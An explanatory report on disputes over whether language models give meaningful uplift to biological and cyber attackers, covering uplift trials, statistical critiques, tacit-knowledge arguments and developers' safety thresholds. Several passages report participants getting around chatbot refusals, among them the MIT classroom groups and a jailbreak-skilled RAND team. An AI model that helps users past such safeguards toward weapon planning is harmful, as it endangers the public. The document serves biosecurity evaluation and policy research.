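# Disputes over whether AI gives real help to biological and cyber attackers

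## What misuse threat models claim and what uplift means

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. Several governments and the companies that build these models plan for the possibility that someone will use one to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Critics reply that these scenarios put too much weight on what the models add compared with everything else an attacker needs.

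The disagreement affects how companies release models. In 2025 several companies released models with heavier safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, people with little or no training in the field, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a summary of an international scientific report carried by AAP. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, from Inside Privacy, notes that the report also found substantial uncertainty about how much such abilities raise real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing a weapon.

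### The terms of the argument

A threat model describes who might attack, by what steps, with what means and to what effect. Meta's threat model, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists the tasks an attacker would give the AI model, the abilities they would exploit and the other tools they might use alongside it. Meta concedes that the route to a catastrophe involves much more than the model, and says it tests only whether the model uniquely enables an essential part of that route. The paper criticizes Meta for not breaking each route into individual steps precisely enough.

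Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Organisations use the word loosely, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute looks at how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI has used the term for differences between one version of a model and the next, which involves no human comparison. The way uplift is reported can also mislead, because a success rate that rises from 2 to 6 percent has tripled but increased by only four percentage points.

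To measure uplift, researchers usually compare people who have a language model with an internet-only group, who may search the web but not use a model. It has become harder to keep the internet-only group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests of models, also lists problems with studies of human participants. Search engines increasingly have AI built in, and participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours, especially if a bonus depends on their score. Such AI use makes the two groups more alike, so it tends to hide uplift.

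A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to arise by chance when there is no real effect. A non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect. If 2 of 20 people succeed at a task without AI and 4 of 20 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but chance alone would often produce such a gap in groups this small. Much of the early evidence on biological uplift comes from studies not much larger than this.

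Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and that is hard to convey in written instructions, such as the feel of handling delicate samples. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) argued, in discussing bioterrorism, that a technology is more than its materials and information. One of the main disputes now is whether AI can substitute for practice.

### An attack as a chain of steps

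Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper in the journal *Health Security*, modelled a biological attack as a chain. A harmful intention leads to an idea, the idea to biological data, the data to a living agent, and someone must then grow, test and release that agent. Failure at any step ends the attempt. If each p stands for the chance of completing a step once the attacker has completed the earlier ones, the chance of the whole attack is

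P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The following example has four steps, and its numbers are invented.

| | Planning | Materials | Laboratory work | Delivery | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.0024 |
| Perfect planning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.0030 |
| Laboratory chance tripled | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.0072 |

If an attacker has an 80% chance of getting the planning right and a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, flawless planning raises the overall chance of success by a quarter. Tripling the laboratory chance to 6% triples the overall chance, even though the laboratory work still fails 94 times in 100. Help with a single step can multiply the overall chance by at most one divided by that step's current chance, which is 1.25 for planning and 50 for laboratory work. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, too, the hardest step is the main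 limit on the actor when steps differ in difficulty.

This is why the two sides argue so much about the bottleneck. Someone who thinks it is wet-lab work, the handling of living material and chemicals, can accept every finding about chatbots' skill at planning and still expect little change in the risk. Anyone who disagrees has to show either that AI helps with that lab work or that planning was harder than it looked.

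Small gains at many steps compound, though. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, took accuracy scores from a 2024 OpenAI study of written answers and treated them as chances of success at five steps. He ran 10,000 simulations, multiplied the chances together, and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. Expected deaths were 500 for people with only the internet and 1,700 for people who also had a chatbot. An average gain of about 28 percent per step is enough to produce this 3.4-fold difference. Walsh offers the exercise as an illustration. A score out of ten for a written answer is not the probability of carrying out the step, and OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference in the underlying scores.

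The chain is also a simplification. An attacker may skip a step or pay someone else to do it, and Walsh warns that not every scenario contains every link. Many of the specialists Righetti interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) doubted that any single hard step now blocks all attempts to cause an epidemic. They preferred to picture several imperfect layers of defence, where removing two layers has a larger effect than the sum of removing each one alone.

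The danger also depends on who the attackers are. Sandberg and Nelson's model has many weak actors and few powerful ones, and attacks with many steps favour the powerful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of completing each step and 10 powerful ones each have a 0.9 chance. If all of them try a four-step attack, on average one weak actor and six or seven powerful ones succeed. If the attack has only two steps, about 100 weak actors and 8 powerful ones succeed. A tool that removes steps, or does them for the user, would therefore shift the danger towards weak actors. Walsh assumed in 2024 that AI could not yet reliably replace a step.

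Righetti ranks possible attackers by capability, from one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree up to world-class teams that probably have state backing. His estimates cover only individuals and very small groups, partly because they are among the least capable today and so have the most room to improve. An expert, meaning a person with advanced training such as a doctorate, starts with much more ability. Righetti guesses that without AI about 20 percent of people with wet-lab biology doctorates could make a virus in a laboratory, compared with 1 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. But only about 150,000 people have such a doctorate, while about 20 million have such a bachelor's degree.

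The share of people who would attempt an attack matters as much as any of this, and nobody can measure it directly. Righetti estimates that fewer than one in a million would try each year, even among those with doctorates. He then supposes that AI enables another 10 percent of the science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with operational planning. Under those assumptions, he estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The 90 percent ranges for the two estimates, 0.02 to 1.4 percent and 0.15 to 13 percent, overlap. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, with similar uncertainty.

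### How the dispute began

The worry took its present form in 2023. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models could make existing capabilities available to more people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Congress that year that models could already fill in some of the harder steps of biological misuse, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated two to three years ahead, a period that has now passed, and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of these steps.

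Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a small, widely cited experiment in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* In a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three groups of three or four people without scientific training questioned chatbots for one hour. The chatbots named candidate pathogens, described in general how scientists produce them, and discussed where materials and outside help might come from. Some chatbots occasionally refused, but the groups mostly got around the refusals. They concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible once researchers had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

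They called the study a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of experiments, and wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. Nobody attempted laboratory work. Unlike ordinary novices, the participants had already heard experts discuss biological risk.

The classroom exercise had no internet-only group, so it cannot show how much the chatbots added to what participants could find with search engines on their own devices. *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a critique on the forum LessWrong, set two conditions for evidence in this field. The information must be hard to get by other means, and lacking it must be a real obstacle to building a weapon. If 99.9 percent of the difficulty lies elsewhere, a model that supplies the information can remove at most 0.1 percent. The critic reported finding most of the alarming material with a handful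 of web searches. The challenge is fair, but searches by one well-informed person don't provide a proper control group either.

Defenders of the concern replied in two ways. One reply came in a follow-up paper that year from an overlapping team, which *Propaganda or Science* quotes. It said the claim had always been that models make the information quicker to understand and make an attack look more feasible, and that this changes behaviour, not that the information is unavailable elsewhere. The critic answered that the same reasoning would have condemned web search. In terms of the chain, the defenders' reply is about how many people try as well as how many succeed, and a comparison of test scores captures only how many succeed.

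The other reply, from commenters, was that the worry concerned future models. Several agreed that existing ones did not seem very helpful. One argued that a model good enough to help substantially with curing cancer would probably help with bioterrorism too. Another granted that AI would become useful for making weapons but noted that paper and electric light are too, and wanted evidence that AI helps weapon-makers more than it helps everyone else. Someone else thought the test should instead be whether a model helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

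### The sceptical case in 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the sceptics' position. It reviews the public evidence on language models as a source of information and planning, and on specialised biological AI tools, which learn from data such as protein sequences and could in principle help design something harmful.

They found four studies on language models. One, a classroom exercise, had no comparison group. Studies by RAND and OpenAI did, and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not fully report its methods or the statistical significance. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies, so they are less independent than they look.

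Peppin and colleagues also argued, independently of those results, that information comes early in the chain and an attacker still needs equipment, materials, specialist training and a way to release the agent. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no empirical study linking better information from a model to success at the later steps, and they called for analyzing the whole chain instead of testing what models know. They judged the biological tools unreliable, short of data and usable mainly by people who already have advanced skills, which leaves states and other sophisticated actors as the main concern.

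Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI remained "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and they said that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Their argument about the chain holds up well, but their reading of the experiments is weaker. They infer from the absence of significant uplift that models do not meaningfully increase the risk, and studies of 45 and 100 people are too small to support that conclusion. The lack of research on the later steps is also not evidence that AI fails to help with them.

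The review is also dated, because the newest models it discusses, Claude 3 and OpenAI's o1, are from 2024 and well behind current ones. OpenAI said then that o1 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts, because the work takes hands-on skills that the model cannot replace. Righetti notes that by 2025 the company was warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

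### Why attacks on computers differ

An attack on a computer system is also a chain, but the steps are different. The attacker has to find a weakness, get in, reach something valuable and do something with it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) observed that a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program, whereas money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge limit who can misuse biological information.

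Cyberattacks are almost entirely digital, so a language model that can run commands may carry out steps itself. In biology, a model can mostly only advise someone who then has to do the work by hand. Peppin and colleagues mention automated laboratories as a possible exception but knew of no public experiments testing this. When a model acts alone, the user's skill may hardly matter, so uplift to a human user captures only part of the danger.

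A program can also make 100 attempts in an afternoon. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with chance p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02, as in the invented laboratory example, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 0.87. In a wet lab, each failure can waste days or weeks as well as materials, and the person may not learn what went wrong.

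Attempts to hack software also usually have a clear result. For example, a login either works or fails. A program can check this automatically, so a model can use the result to adjust its next attempt. Automatic checking makes hacking skill easier to train and test than laboratory skill.

Real attackers still face obstacles. Defenders notice repeated failures and block the source, so attempts against a live target are not independent. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair a system's flaws first. But computer attacks are common enough for investigators to study directly, and AAP reports that criminals already use general-purpose AI in them. Biological attacks are so rare that researchers have had to estimate AI's contribution mostly from experiments, starting with the cheapest kind, in which participants write a plan.

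## Experiments on written plans and answers in biology

In 2024, sceptics relied on two controlled experiments, which were both published that January and tested models from 2023. In each, some participants had a language model and others had only the internet. They wrote down how they would carry out a biological attack or a stage of one, and experts graded their answers.

### Attack plans written by teams

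For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran an exercise at RAND with 12 teams of three researchers. Each team ideally included a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. The teams played attackers in four scenarios: a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company preparing the ground for a conventional campaign. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed models, LLM A or LLM B. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write an operational plan.

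Eight graders, four from biology and four from security, scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days to discuss their differences before giving final scores. Mouton and colleagues then combined the biological score B and the operational score O into a single viability score, √(B × O), which is lower for a lopsided plan than for a balanced one with the same total. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one with two 3s gets 3.0.

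| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 times in 100. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

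RAND wrote in its summary that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The study compared four plans with eight, so this result is consistent with a wide range of effects. The published figures imply a 95 percent interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could detect a change of roughly one point, which is more than a quarter of the average internet-only score, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would require a sample ten times as large. The study therefore makes a large improvement unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

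A team's members seem to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The other was skilled at getting around models' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues credit this to the team's careful reading of academic papers, not to the model. The score may also be too high, because the graders did not formally discuss this team's plan, and their discussions lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

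The study also tested models with their 2023 safeguards on, so it provides little evidence of how much an unrestricted model would have helped. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but users had to check its answers.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time. The best support for this is the chat logs and the fact that no plan, written with or without a model, reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk."

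### A disputed correction

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams. Fifty were experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of the experts and half of the students, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, which made four groups of 25.

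Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it, and usually spent 20 to 30 minutes on each. Every task concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Graders scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy and completeness without knowing which came from participants with GPT-4. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for experts without it, and 0.25 points higher for students with it than for students without it. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.41 points higher for students with it. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, and GPT-4 did not make participants faster.

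Experts and students used different versions of the model, so nobody can tell how much of the experts' apparently larger gain came from their expertise and how much from the version they used. Experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, because OpenAI wanted to see the model's full ability without relying on participants to know how to get around refusals. Students had the ordinary version and spent a noticeable amount of time trying to work around its safeguards.

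Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected in February 2024 that OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction had hidden a real effect. A researcher who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent cutoff has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The correction guards against this by dividing the cutoff by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.001. Marcus argued that this suits a search through many unrelated hypotheses, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate.

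A footnote in the study supports him on this point. OpenAI acknowledged there that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. It made the correction, as is standard practice, because it had tested each measure, task and group separately. It also warned readers against relying on the result. Standard methods are designed to avoid false alarms, it wrote, but in a test meant as an early warning, missing a danger may do far more harm.

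Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that on all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain stronger people, it would tend to lead on every task. He also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. If the model made no difference and five experts would have reached 8 anyway, the chance of at least four of them being in the GPT-4 group would be about one in six.

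Marcus was right that the study should not reassure anyone. He proposed using more experts and a single test that the researchers choose in advance, which would have settled more than any argument over the correction. Even a statistically significant result would have meant a gain of less than one point out of 10 on a written answer, and OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous.

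### What changed with newer models

Both studies are out of date because they tested models far weaker than current ones. By 2025 the gains were large enough to show up in small trials. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer errors that would make the plan fail. Anthropic presents this as an update to RAND's result. But it also removed the models' safeguards for the trial, so better models may not explain the whole change.

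Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants in the model group could choose among several leading models of mid-2025. The paper reports as its main finding that they were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), rather than the share of right answers. Adjusted accuracy was about 5 percent in the internet-only group and just over 17 percent in the model group, or roughly three and a half times as high.

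Novices with AI models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for experts and 5.1 percent for novices with only the internet. The experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models scored 49.2 percent, while novices using models scored 25.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the most out of the models. The uplift on such a test could therefore be larger than measured, since a novice who copied a good model's answers would have scored higher.

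The models gave no advantage on one of the eight tests, a long virology design task, where the internet-only group scored 58.2 percent and the model group 53.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given all the novices the key published paper for that task. If they are right, much of the models' benefit comes from finding the right literature, which would fit the sceptics' view of them as a faster search engine. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

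The experiment was also narrower than eight tests might suggest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each. Some participants had already tested language models before. Zhang and colleagues add that 89.6 percent of participants with models did not report trouble with safeguards, but this does not show whether the safeguards would stop someone who asked for a weapon.

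Writing a complete plan is harder than answering a set of questions, because one mistake can ruin the plan. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons background 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

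The 12 participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these fatal mistakes, and the 10 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 over five runs. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. It reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, which had just six people. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still contained two fatal mistakes.

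In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. The trial had no internet-only group for comparison, so the graders had to estimate the model's contribution.

Even a perfect protocol would not show that its author could carry it out. Anthropic notes that the laboratory work in its trial is difficult even for experts, and this is why researchers have since turned to trials in real laboratories. Grading can also understate the danger of a plan. An attacker with months to spare may discover a fatal mistake when the first attempt fails and then correct it, but a trial participant does no further work after handing in the plan.

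### From test scores to safeguards

Developers have to act on these results anyway. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

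Anthropic was among the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, starting with Claude Opus 4. This reverses the sceptics' burden of proof, since Anthropic now adds safeguards unless it can rule the danger out. Mythos Preview came nowhere near the 1.8 mark in the protocol trial, but Anthropic still applied the safeguards for the lower threshold. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 treat both models as having reached that threshold.

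Such caution also affects ordinary users. When a biology question triggered its safeguards, Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, switched to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut these switches by about 85 percent in testing and was expected to make them far less frequent on everyday health questions.

The higher threshold depends more on judgment. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked whether at least a third of its expert testers, and no fewer than three, rated the model's help as comparable to a world-leading expert's. No tester gave it that rating. Anthropic decided that the later Claude Mythos 5 was also below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

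Between those two releases, Anthropic reworded the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and it had already warned in the Mythos Preview card that the old wording, read literally, covered many existing models. Still, a threshold is a weaker commitment if the company rewrites it as its models approach it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how much a model eases particular bottlenecks.

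In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. He quotes system card passages reporting that no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but that graders estimated reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz expects that someone will one day find a way around the models' failures of judgment, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

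Simple arithmetic supports his doubt. If a protocol has 18 points where a mistake is fatal, as in Anthropic's trial, and the writer has the same independent chance q of getting each one right, the chance of making no fatal mistakes is q¹⁸. With an average of 4.3 mistakes, q is about 0.76, and fewer than 1 protocol in 100 would have no fatal mistakes. At an average of 1.8 mistakes the share is 15 percent, and at 0.9 it is 40 percent. Steady improvement would therefore produce almost no protocols without fatal mistakes for a long time, and then a good many. A developer that tracks the average number of mistakes could anticipate this earlier than one that waits for the first protocol without a fatal mistake, but neither would have much warning if a new technique removed most of the mistakes at once.

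## Whether lack of laboratory skill stops novices

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argued in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Her article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* extends the argument to AI. She writes that since the 1980s people have predicted that one new technology after another would let untrained people make these weapons, but that the history of actual weapons programmes does not support those predictions.

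### Why instructions may not be enough

Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff could not make the weapon with them. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside the staff. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and surroundings then took three more years of testing. The plant took five years to reach production, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

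Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that know-how is spread across people, teams and organisations. A technician may do something essential without noticing it, so a colleague can learn it only by working alongside them for a long time. A team also has knowledge that no member has alone, which is lost when the team breaks up. Secret programmes have particular trouble building up such knowledge because the precautions that hide them also hinder learning. A biological agent must then survive large-scale production, processing and release, which each require different skills. Even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not solve.

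She argues that novices cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even correct advice is only text, which does not give them the skill to follow it or adapt it to local conditions. Better models would weaken the first argument much more than the second.

The Soviet case applies only partly to a small group with a chatbot. The staff at Stepnogorsk were trying to produce a weapon for a state arsenal, whereas a small group might hope that a contagious virus would spread by itself. The staff also worked from documents, but a chatbot can answer questions and analyze a photograph of a failed experiment, though it cannot correct someone's technique in person.

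In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink had expected AI assistants to help little with muscle memory, such as handling a pipette. He thought they could help more with unwritten adjustments to a procedure and with problems that draw on several fields. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that tips someone could write down are only one part of tacit knowledge.

### Learning without formal training

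Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge the idea that tacit knowledge is necessary at all. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who used the internet to teach himself to build the bomb for his 2011 attack. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia essay that summarises the paper, notes that written instructions alone were not enough for him, and that he also had to choose between methods and solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey maintain that his work was more complex than handling cells and animal viruses.

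The case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where cultures can die or be overrun by stray microbes. Breivik's manifesto also advocated using anthrax, but Bleek notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that no evidence has emerged that Breivik obtained the bacterium or could produce it. A single success also does not show how many amateurs tried something similar and gave up.

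Breivik also built his bomb without AI. If persistence and internet access are enough, tacit knowledge is a weak barrier, but AI also has less to add. His case is therefore stronger evidence of the danger from determined amateurs than of any added danger from chatbots.

Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They report that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, but no novice tried to follow that guidance in a laboratory. In the June 2025 version of the paper, they called for better tests of models but warned that such tests might already be too late to make a difference.

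### Basic skills and expert judgement

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that treating tacit knowledge as one barrier makes it look higher than it is. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to new equipment takes months to years, and that learning to diagnose a failure no manual describes takes years.

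Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but say that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. To show that many people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022. They also cite the 7,500 students, some still in high school, who compete each year to engineer organisms.

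Most of those people had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask, but someone preparing an attack in secret might have none of these. The numbers are good evidence that people can learn the basics, but weaker evidence that they can do so alone. The claim about the simplest route matters more, and outsiders can hardly check it because publishing the full evidence would reveal the route.

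Current models are an unreliable substitute for expert judgement when an attack does need it. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well and did better when given a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have had relevant knowledge that they failed to use. However, the criteria follow what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose points for a different but reasonable choice.

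### A trial with 153 novices

Few researchers have tested this with people doing laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten inexperienced staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory to carry out a common bacterial experiment. Three of the five who had a chatbot finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

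*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to models and 76 to an internet-only group. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

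Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no procedures, and the participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The group with AI access could use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

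The tasks imitated parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a safer virus that cannot replicate by itself. Three were core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The success rates come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
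|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759).

Models seemed to help most with cell culture, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7 versus 62.5 percent) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). But excluding dropouts can upset the balance between groups that random assignment is meant to create.

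More than half of the novices in the internet-only group kept their cells alive without AI. This task takes clean technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The result supports SecureBio's view that novices can pick up basic skills fairly quickly. Yet 93 percent of the same group failed to complete the core tasks, so learning one basic skill did not get most people through the whole sequence.

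The conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a ready-made laboratory and never had to join the tasks into one continuous process. But they had only 156 hours in the laboratory, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask anyone for help.

### Why nine completions settle so little

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the internet-only rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut novices' chances of success to about a quarter or raised them more than two and a half times. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher success rate.

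Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting much higher success rates than they saw, 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. They calculate that, at the internet-only rate they observed, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have missed even a tripling about one time in four.

After the trial, the researchers designed an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. It includes information that the main result leaves out, since a person who fails one core task may still complete others. They estimate that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a doubling, but a fivefold gain looks very unlikely. If a 1.42-fold gain applied to each of three independent tasks, it would compound to almost threefold. But for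 the core sequence itself, the same analysis gives only a 1.32-fold gain, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few capable people could put their group ahead at many steps.

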